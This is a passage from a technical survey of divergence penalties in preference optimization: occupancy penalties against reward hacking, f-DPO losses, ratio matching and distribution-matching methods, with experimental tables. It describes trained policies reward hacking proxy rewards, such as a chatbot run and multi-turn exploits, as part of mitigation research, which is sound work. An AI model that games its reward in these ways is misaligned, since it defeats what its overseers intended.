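| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

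Glucose gives the clearest evidence for occupancy measures. None of the 21 coefficients tried for the two action penalties produced a median better than the reference policy's −72.6. Weak penalties allowed hacking, and strong ones didn't improve on the reference policy. State-action occupancy penalties reached −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL, so the choice between occupancy and action penalties mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

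Results in the other environments are less uniform. In traffic, action penalties already worked well, and the state-only chi-squared penalty did much worse. In the pandemic simulator, state-only KL had the highest median, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. State-action chi-squared closed roughly 85% of that gap in traffic and glucose.

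The theorem does not explain all of this success. In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the best coefficient for state-action chi-squared was 0.2σ, and the guarantee holds there only if the correlation is at least 0.98. A coefficient of σ would be safe at any correlation, yet in the glucose simulator it produced a median of −113.3, well below the reference policy. The theorem assumes exact occupancy ratios and exact optimization, which training does not provide.

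### The chatbot experiment

For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion provided the true reward. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs. When GPT-4o mini compared the tuned models' responses with the reference policy's, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. Across seeds, win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% for chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% for KL. KL's range was wider because one of its runs ended in reward hacking.

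Chi-squared was also less sensitive to its coefficient. Its median beat the reference policy at five of the nine values tested, compared with two for KL. The search was coarse, though, and may have missed KL's best setting.

In both runs, Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to the PPO loss instead of using the discriminator algorithm. The penalty was β(u + 1/u − 2) for chi-squared and β(log u + 1/u − 1) for KL, where u is the density ratio of the sampled response. These terms average to the intended divergences, but their gradients don't average to the divergences' gradients, because a loss term treats the sampled responses as fixed. On fresh samples, the average gradient of the KL term is that of forward KL, and the average gradient of the chi-squared term is that of χ²/2 plus forward KL. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of adding chi-squared to forward KL than to a test of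 chi-squared against the standard reverse KL penalty.

### A worst-case version

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) identifies two practical problems with ORPO. First, it updates the discriminator too few times per round, so its policies still visit states and actions that the reference policy never reaches. Second, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

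Liu and colleagues also derive a tighter bound. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and find the worst one for a given policy. If z is the policy's gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, its gain in true reward is at least

r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

standard deviations. Subtracting z² removes the part of the divergence that the gain in proxy reward already accounts for. For the policy in the three-response example, this raises the guaranteed true reward from 0.49 to 0.67, which is the actual value. (With only three responses, the worst reward function that fits the constraints is the true one.) The square root means that the penalty is not an f-divergence, so χPO's derivation does not carry over to it.

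In the same five environments, the worst-case method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO, as expected given that it trains on the worst-case reward, and remained competitive on true reward. A broader test scored the policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The worst-case method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Training ORPO's discriminator for longer also made its policies more robust.

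Liu and colleagues note that no principled method exists for finding the best correlation. They searched over several values and picked the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### When no coefficient works

A penalty can separate good policies from hacking ones only if the good policies stay closer to the reference policy, relative to what they earn. Suppose a good policy has proxy reward J_G and divergence D_G, a hacking policy has J_H and D_H, and the reference policy has J_ref. If the hacking policy has the higher proxy reward and the larger divergence, the penalized objective ranks the good policy first only when

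(J_H − J_G)/(D_H − D_G) < β < (J_G − J_ref)/D_G.

If a good policy must differ greatly from the reference policy, this interval can be empty.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for suitable coefficients in four gridworlds with ten seeds each. They trained their reference policy in a version of each gridworld without the opportunity to hack. When the policies took 5% of their actions at random, a suitable coefficient for √χ² existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four gridworlds. For KL, the figures were 40%, 50%, 0% and 0%. With another way of adding randomness, both divergences had a suitable coefficient for every seed in one gridworld and for none in the other three.

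This check compares three fixed policies and does not train any policy with the penalty. Training might find another policy that improves on the reference without hacking. The choice of reference policy also matters. In the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added, so a much better policy was close to it.

Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the experiences a policy learns from instead of holding the policy near a reference. When an experience is surprising, their algorithm forecasts the policy that would result with and without learning from it, and rejects the experience if it lowers the estimated return. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward, but it needs initial data free of reward hacking.

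### From single replies to agents

For single replies, occupancy and action penalties are the same under any f-divergence because the prompt has the same probability under both policies and cancels from the occupancy ratio. When each token counts as a separate action, the two penalties are still equivalent for KL, provided the penalty sums the divergences over all tokens. This is because the state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce.

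Chi-squared divergence does not add up across tokens in this way. If each of 200 independent tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the sum is 2, but the divergence for the whole response is 1.01²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 6.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Different commands can leave files or a database in the same state, and an occupancy penalty on that state would ignore harmless differences in wording or command order. However, if the state includes the entire transcript, the summed action KL and the occupancy KL are again equal, because the tools respond with the same probabilities under both policies. The advantage of an occupancy penalty therefore depends on a state description that leaves out irrelevant detail, and such a description may be hard to find for open-ended language tasks.

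Reward hacking also occurs in longer interactions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a policy over several turns with a simulated user, where the reward was the average score of the policy's replies. Some of the policy's exploits were the same as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses an occupancy constraint to make DPO usable over many turns, rather than to prevent reward hacking. In a multi-turn task, the normalizing constant Z depends on the state, and two trajectories pass through different states, so Z does not cancel as it does in ordinary DPO. Constraining the state-action occupancy measure makes Z independent of the state, and normalizing for length handles trajectories with different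 numbers of steps. The resulting loss worked well on three agent tasks.

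## Direct preference optimization with general f-divergences

χPO belongs to a family of losses called f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each member replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with the link function of another divergence. Besides determining the optimal policy, the link sets how strongly each preference pair changes the model during training.

### The loss and the constant that cancels

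When every response keeps some probability, r(y) = βf'(u(y)) + λ, and the constant λ cancels from the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βf'(u_w) − βf'(u_l).

Call the right side the margin, m. Substituting it into the reward model's loss gives

L_f-DPO = −E[log σ(m)].

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

−βσ(−m) [w(u_w) ∇log π(y_w|x) − w(u_l) ∇log π(y_l|x)], where w(u) = u f''(u).

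The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded preference. The weight w(u) is the reciprocal of the sensitivity defined earlier, so it is small wherever a change in reward shifts the optimal policy a lot.

| Divergence | Margin m | Weight w(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log(u_w/u_l) | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | β log[u_w(1 + u_l)/(u_l(1 + u_w))] | 1/(1 + u) |
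| Forward KL | β(1/u_l − 1/u_w) | 1/u |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (β/α)(u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α)) | u^(−α) |

### One pair under three divergences

At the start of training, both density ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 for every divergence. At that point, reverse and forward KL give identical updates, and Jensen–Shannon gives updates half as large. The next table shows what happens later in training, with β = 0.1. The last two columns give the factors that multiply the gradients of the two log-probabilities.

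| u_w and u_l | Divergence | Loss | Upward push on y_w | Downward push on y_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.49 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | Jensen–Shannon | 0.58 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| | Forward KL | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | Reverse KL | 0.58 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| | Jensen–Shannon | 0.59 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| | Forward KL | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.81 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
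| | Jensen–Shannon | 0.81 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| | Forward KL | 9.0 | 10 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the preferred response has become ten times as likely, and the Jensen–Shannon and forward KL losses have almost stopped raising its probability. Their links are bounded above, so extra probability adds little to the implied reward. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, the model can assign the recorded preference a probability of at most 51.7% under Jensen–Shannon and 52.5% under forward KL, however likely the preferred response becomes. To fit the labels better than this, training has to make the rejected response less likely.

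If the preferred response keeps its reference probability, a reward gap of 1 requires making the rejected response only 11 times less likely under forward KL, compared with about 22,000 times under reverse KL and 44,000 times under Jensen–Shannon. After this reduction, the forward KL loss provides little further signal. The same happens in the second case, even though both responses have become much less likely there.

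If the pair is in the wrong order, the factor 1/u makes the forward KL gradient very large. In the third case, forward KL pushes the preferred response up about 180 times as hard as reverse KL does. The factor can be much larger for real responses. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% less likely, 1/u is about 28,500.

### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues first compared the losses on movie reviews with GPT-2-large, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At a given divergence from the reference policy, f-DPO reached higher rewards than PPO with the same divergences, even though PPO trained directly on the true reward. Reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest.

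They then tuned Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies. In the next table, accuracy means agreement with the dataset's preference labels. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses to the same prompt, so lower values mean more variety.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
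| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one pair, and each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. Forward KL's accuracy was only slightly above chance.

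A policy can rank the dataset's labeled pairs correctly and still write responses that people dislike. Agreement with the labels is therefore not a separate measure of true reward, and these results tell us more about diversity than about overoptimization. In GPT-4's evaluation of the models' own answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Jensen–Shannon ranked above reverse KL, the opposite of their order by accuracy.

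Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, repeated the comparison with the same base model and dataset. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 test prompts against the dataset's preferred responses and against those of the starting model. (Their entropy values are on a different scale from the ones above.)

| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
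|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| Chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 |

The forward KL policy is close to the starting model in win rate and entropy, so much of its diversity may reflect how little training changed it. This is consistent with the small cuts its loss requires. Kim and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every loss, so their results do not show whether forward KL would do better with a smaller β. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared lead DPO by no more than that.

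Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Tuning can raise this error by at most the average over prompts of

2√(2 KL(π || π_ref)).

The bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at a KL divergence of only 1/8, so it gives no guarantee at larger divergences. In the experiments, calibration error grew as training continued, and a larger β limited the growth.

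### Nonconvex functions and falling probabilities

The f in an f-DPO loss does not need to be convex. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that if f' has a limit at zero, the loss follows from the penalized objective exactly when that limit is minus infinity. This condition keeps every response's probability above zero. If f is nonconvex, however, the penalty is no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative.

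Pipano and colleagues are mainly concerned with likelihood displacement, the tendency of DPO to make both preferred and rejected responses less likely. They show that the f-DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset and so doesn't keep the policy near the reference on unseen responses. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the optimal policy gives every response in the data a density ratio of at most c, the point where f is smallest. For DPO c is 0.37, and for χPO it is 0.57. They therefore recommend functions with c of at least 1.

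However, c can change without changing the loss. Subtracting u − 1 from DPO's f(u) = u log u moves the minimum to u = 1 but only shifts the link by a constant, which cancels from the margin, so the loss is still DPO. A different value of c therefore cannot by itself explain why one loss displaces probability less than another, and the explanation has to come from the shape of the link.

SquaredPO uses f(u) = (log u)²/2, where u is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The link, (log u)/u, peaks at u = e, about 2.7, so if a preferred response becomes more than e times as likely as it was under the reference model, the loss lowers its probability. If the response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its weight w(u) rises to 33, compared with 1 under DPO. The weight grows without limit as u approaches zero, so the implementation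 caps the factor 1/u at e⁵⁰.

Pipano and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries with β = 0.01 and measured win rates against the untuned model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

SquaredPO was stable, but it barely improved on the model it started from. It was stable partly because it regularizes more strongly than DPO at the same β. At this β, with the preferred response unchanged, a reward gap of 1 requires making the rejected response about 30 times less likely under SquaredPO and e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under DPO. The settings were standard for DPO and were not tuned for SquaredPO.

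The effect on displacement was much clearer. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling through all four epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With the smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and another dataset, the figures were 36% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

### Ratio matching

Kim and colleagues keep DPO's optimal policy and change only the loss used to reach it. Let ρ = e^(−m), where m is the DPO margin. If labelers prefer y_w with probability p, then at the DPO optimum ρ equals (1 − p)/p, the odds that they prefer the other response. Training can therefore aim to match ρ to these odds.

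To measure the mismatch, they use a Bregman divergence, the gap between a strictly convex function h and its tangent line. The labelers' odds are unknown, but they drop out when the divergence is averaged over the recorded preferences, leaving the loss

E[h'(ρ)ρ − h(ρ) − h'(1/ρ)].

One choice of h gives log(1 + ρ), which is the DPO loss. Kim and colleagues prove that every valid h gives the same optimum if the model is flexible enough. Their preferred family, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has a parameter that controls how much weight confident pairs get. When this parameter is −1/2, one of the values they use, the loss reduces to e^(−m/2). If labelers prefer y_w 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.8e^(−m/2) + 0.2e^(m/2), which is minimized at m = log 4, the same as for DPO.

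The two losses weight pairs differently during training. At a margin of 3, the derivative with respect to m has size 0.11 under e^(−m/2) and 0.05 under DPO. At a margin of −3, the sizes are 2.24 and 0.95. The size of DPO's derivative never exceeds 1, while that of the exponential loss is unbounded, so a wrong label that the model confidently contradicts can do more harm under the exponential loss.

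On Anthropic HH, SBA won 57.0% of comparisons with the preferred responses, and DPO won 48.5%. SBA also had higher entropy, at 3.01 against 2.80. On TL;DR with GPT-J, SBA won 61% and DPO won 47%. Adding SBA to f-DPO with the Jensen–Shannon link raised the win rate from 52% to 55% and entropy from 2.72 to 2.86.

Ratio matching also improved larger models, raising Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% with DPO to 19.1%. Applied to SimPO, a DPO variant that uses no reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 53.7% to 55.9%. These gains come from better optimization. The optimum is still DPO's exponential solution, so ratio matching adds no protection against overrated rare responses.

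A separate line of work uses f to measure the difference between preferred and rejected responses. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) gives the general loss as

−E₊[g(r)] + E₋[f*(g(r))],

where the first average runs over preferred responses, the second over rejected ones, f* is the convex conjugate and r is the policy's implied reward. The function g keeps its output within the range that f* accepts. At its minimum, the loss equals minus the f-divergence between the two groups, so training amounts to estimating how far apart they are. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists three existing methods as special cases: KTO with total variation, BCO with Jensen–Shannon and KLDO with KL. Total variation is usable here even though it cannot produce an f-DPO loss, because this f does not penalize distance from the reference policy.

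### Choosing or learning the link

The alpha family makes the link adjustable through one number. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, note that f-DPO found no α that beat ordinary DPO. They apply the alpha link to SimPO instead, with the implied reward

β(1 − p̄^(−α))/α,

where p̄ is the geometric mean probability per token. Setting α to zero recovers SimPO's logarithm.

Averaging over tokens limits the explosive growth seen with forward KL. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% less likely, 1/p̄ rises by only 5%. On AlpacaEval 2, AlphaPO with a tuned α improved on SimPO by 7% to 10% and on DPO by 15% to 50%, in relative terms, for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. With Gemma-2-9B, it was only competitive. Since the method has no reference policy, its gains support changing the shape of the link but don't show which divergence to use as a penalty.

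Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched for a link automatically. They replaced the KL penalty with a Bregman divergence between the policies and represented the link as a small neural network. They used an evolutionary search that trained agents with 256 variants of the loss at a time and favored variants whose agents earned more true reward. The task was to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk without using one leg.

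When the search kept the usual log σ and varied only the link, it found DPO again. Varying the outer function as well raised the reward from DPO's 3,528 to as much as 3,736, and adding a learned supervised term raised it to 3,931. But losses with learned outer functions did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that the search had overfitted to the robot task, where the data cover most situations.

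*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search in which a language model proposed new outer functions while the log link stayed fixed. The best one scored 7.95 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for DPO. A publicly released DPO model scored 7.81, so the gain was smaller than the difference between the two DPO models.

Other methods use data to choose the divergence, or change it during training. *DPO Kernels* (2025) proposes selecting among several divergences based on support overlap, drift magnitude, kurtosis and smoothness. *APO* (Wang, 2025), which is unrelated to f-DPO, varies α during online training. Its divergence measures distance to a target built from the rewards of sampled responses. Training starts at α = 0.9, close to forward KL, and α moves toward 0.35 only while the policy is confident and improving. On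 mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, this schedule performed about as well as a fixed α of 0.6 and the other baselines. Values below about 0.3 made entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward.

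## Matching a target distribution with forward KL and other divergences

The f-DPO losses use a different divergence in the penalty toward the reference policy, which changes the optimal policy. Other methods fix the optimal policy first, then use a divergence to measure how far the trained policy is from it.

### From penalized reward to a target

Let p be the target distribution, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). As the derivation of the exponential solution showed, the penalized objective can be rewritten in terms of the reverse KL divergence from the policy π to p:

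E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π || p).

Z does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to p. Because the equation holds for every policy, a policy's objective value falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its reverse KL to p. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

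In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the identity to separate two problems: choosing the target and producing text from it. A developer can fail at the first by picking a target that does not reflect what people want, and at the second by training a model that never reaches the target.

They also argue that matching a target explains the success of KL-penalized training better than maximizing reward does. Maximizing reward alone makes a model repeat its highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. Matching a target with forward KL gives results comparable to KL-penalized training, although it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

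### One optimum, different errors

If the policy can equal the target distribution p, then every f-divergence between them is minimized when it does. *DRIFT* (2026) shows that forward and reverse KL also agree to second order when the policy is close to p, so the choice between them matters mainly when the policy is far from p.

Real models usually don't match the target p exactly. To sample from p one token at a time, a model has to weight each possible next token by the average of exp(r/β) over everything that could follow it. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2021 proof that models that generate text token by token cannot represent every such target.

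To see what each direction of KL then does, suppose a letter has a greeting and a closing, each either formal or casual. In the target distribution the two styles almost always match, but the model has to sample them independently.

| Distribution | Both formal | Both casual | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Closest in forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Closest in reverse KL | 95.3% | 0.06% | 4.7% |

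Forward KL keeps both styles, but half of the letters are now of a kind that the target hardly ever produces. With reverse KL, nearly all letters are acceptable, but one style has almost disappeared. (A mirror-image solution that favors casual letters is equally close.)

### Distributional policy gradients

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, derive the target from constraints instead of a learned reward. A constraint can apply to every text, such as requiring a certain word, or to the texts as a whole, such as requiring half of all biographies to be about women. The target is the distribution that satisfies the constraints with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

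If every text must satisfy a constraint, the target is the original model restricted to the texts that satisfy it. If only a certain proportion of texts must have a feature, the target multiplies the original probability of each text with that feature by a constant factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, so reaching 50% requires a factor of 12.5.

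Training minimizes the forward KL divergence KL(p || π), whose gradient is −E_p[∇log π]. Nobody can sample from p directly, so the algorithm samples from a proposal distribution q and corrects with importance weights. For each sampled text y, it changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(P(y)/q(y)) ∇log π(y),

where P is the target before normalization, so P = Zp. Leaving out Z only rescales the step size. (This shortcut works for a single distribution over texts. With many prompts, each has its own Z.)

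The proposal starts as the original model, and the current policy replaces it whenever the policy is closer to the target. This matters for rare features such as the word "amusing", which appears in only about one in 17,000 of the original model's texts. All the other texts have a weight of zero.

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which every text had to meet a constraint. PPO with a KL penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than their method, but its texts were less varied and its training was less stable. When the constraint was a "very positive" tone, two sentences made up 80% of PPO's 10,000 samples. The exact solution of PPO's objective would have kept the original model's proportions among very positive texts, so PPO collapsed because it failed to reach that solution.

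Their own method also fell short of its targets. It raised the share of biographies about women to about 36%, against a target of 50%. When the targets were 100% scientists and 50% women, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women.

### f-DPG

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extend the method to any f-divergence. Their algorithm, f-DPG, samples from the current policy and uses the gradient

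∇D_f(π || p) = E_π[f'(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y)].

This is an ordinary policy gradient with −f'(π/p) in place of the reward. Here the link function f' is applied to the ratio of policy to target. Z is the average of P(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples, and the algorithm keeps a running estimate of it from all samples so far.

Let v = p(y)/π(y), so v is large for texts the policy produces too rarely. The table shows the substitute reward, shifted so that it equals zero at v = 1.

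| Divergence from target | Substitute reward | At v = 100 | At v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | v − 1 | 99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | log v | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + v)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | ±1/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives large weight to texts that are likely under the target but unlikely under the policy, so a few samples can dominate an update. Reverse KL heavily penalizes texts that are unlikely under the target. The penalty is infinite for texts with zero probability under the target, so reverse KL cannot be used with hard constraints.

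Go and colleagues tested the four divergences on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In one task the reward came from a sentiment classifier, and in another the texts had to contain a particular word. A lower Self-BLEU score means the texts are more varied.

| Divergence from target | Entropy (sentiment) | Self-BLEU (sentiment) | Texts with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 45% |
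| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 60% |

Reverse KL produced the highest sentiment score and the least variety. The differences in variety are clear in Self-BLEU, but those in entropy are within one standard deviation. On the word task, variety was about the same for all four divergences, and forward KL did worst, even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL itself. They attribute this to the high variance of forward KL's weights.

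Another experiment used a target that the model could match exactly. Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews and trained it to become the original GPT-2 again. With reverse KL, the model lost entropy early on but recovered and reached the target. With forward KL, it made slow progress, and its total variation distance from the target grew. The settings should have favored forward KL, because Go and colleagues tuned them only for that divergence. Poor optimization can therefore matter as much as a limited model.

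They recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default. The ranking on the sentiment task stayed roughly the same up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the texts were only 40 tokens long and the models were all small by current standards.

### EXO and f-PO

Ji and colleagues' method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), needs neither sampling during training nor an estimate of Z. It draws K responses from the reference policy and computes two distributions over them:

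- the policy's, u_i / Σ u_j, where u is the density ratio
- the target's, exp(r_i/β) / Σ exp(r_j/β).

Using density ratios instead of probabilities corrects for the fact that the samples come from the reference policy. Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the target's distribution. The loss is the reverse KL from the policy's distribution to the target's. As K grows, its gradient approaches that of the penalized objective, up to a constant factor. A policy equal to p has zero loss for any K.

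Reversing the direction of this KL gives a generalized DPO loss, which reduces to DPO when there are two responses and a recorded preference. DPO thus uses both directions, since its reverse KL penalty determines the target and its loss fits the policy to that target with forward KL.

On movie reviews, EXO reached higher true reward than DPO and PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Ji and colleagues also tuned Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR and compared its summaries with the ones labelers had preferred. The table gives win rates according to GPT-4 and a reward model trained on the same preference data.

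| Method | Trained on | Reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| DPO (generalized) | Reward model | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 76.4% | 64.0% |
| PPO | Reward model | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| Best-of-128 | Reward model | 75.8% | 60.0% |

EXO's lead over DPO on preference pairs is not due only to the direction of KL. Each recorded preference gives one response a probability of 1 and the other 0, which would make the reverse KL infinite, so EXO uses 1 − ε and ε instead. This smoothing changes the optimum when labelers disagree. If 80% of them prefer one response, DPO's optimal policy implies a preference of 80%, while EXO's has log-odds of (0.8 − 0.2) log((1 − ε)/ε), which is a preference of 94% for ε = 0.01. At the same β, which Ji and colleagues used for both methods, EXO's optimal policy is therefore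 further from the reference.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two distributions over K samples and allows any f-divergence between them. DPO and EXO are special cases. The paper swaps the names of the two KL directions, so it describes DPO as reverse KL. With an alpha divergence, f-PO matched or outperformed other methods on standard benchmarks, and its best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.3% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

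f-PO and f-DPO have similar names but use the divergence differently. Chi-squared limits density ratios in χPO but would not do so in f-PO, because the target would still be exponential in the reward. With smoothed preference labels, the optimum in f-PO, as in EXO, depends on the divergence as well as the data.

### Group-level matching for reasoning

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies distribution matching to reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method that samples several answers to a question and scores each one relative to the group. GRPO tends to settle on one kind of solution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes this to reverse KL, but *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes it to training dynamics, because the objective does not depend on how probability is spread over correct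 answers.

Their method, DMPO, adds a matching term to the GRPO loss. For a group of eight answers from the current policy, the target is

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α),

where α is a temperature. The policy's distribution over the group is

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ exp(φ_j),

where φ_i is the average log-probability per token of answer i. The added term is the mean squared difference between p_i and q_i. Normalizing within the group avoids the sum over all possible answers, and the target leaves out the reference policy.

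Because log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, a model that matches the target perfectly would not sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), contrary to what Li and colleagues state. Suppose α is 1 and two 400-token answers differ in reward by 1. Sampling in proportion to exp(r/α) would make the better answer e times as likely as the other. A perfect match instead requires their average log-probabilities per token to differ by 1, which makes the better answer e⁴⁰⁰ times as likely.

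They chose squared error over forward KL because the forward KL gradient contains the factor p_i/q_i, which can become very large. However, this factor multiplies the gradient of q_i, which is proportional to q_i, so the q_i in the denominator cancels. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) derives exact group-level gradients for both directions of KL. For forward KL, the coefficient on each answer's score is q_i − p_i, whose absolute value never exceeds 1.

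Squared error is worse than either KL at raising the score of a good answer that the policy rarely gives. In a group of two equally good answers where the policy gives one of them only 1% of the probability, forward KL raises that answer's score with a coefficient of 0.49, reverse KL with 0.045 and squared error with 0.0097.

DMPO nevertheless outperformed GRPO. On visual versions of ten hard optimization problems, Li and colleagues measured how close a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions came to those of heuristic solvers, counting invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On text versions, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

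It is less clear that covering more solutions caused the gains. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the visual problems, about the same as GRPO, and a version with Jensen–Shannon in place of squared error scored 38.6%. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model confidently using varied strategies, but these scores measure solution quality, not variety.

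A group-level method can protect only the answers it samples, and an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. Even for sampled answers, guarantees can be loose. *TMPO* (2026), which uses forward KL to match groups of trajectories in image generation, proves that no sampled trajectory falls short of its target probability by more than √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02, this allows a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points, when an equal share in a group of eight is only 12.5%.

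### Reward errors in the target

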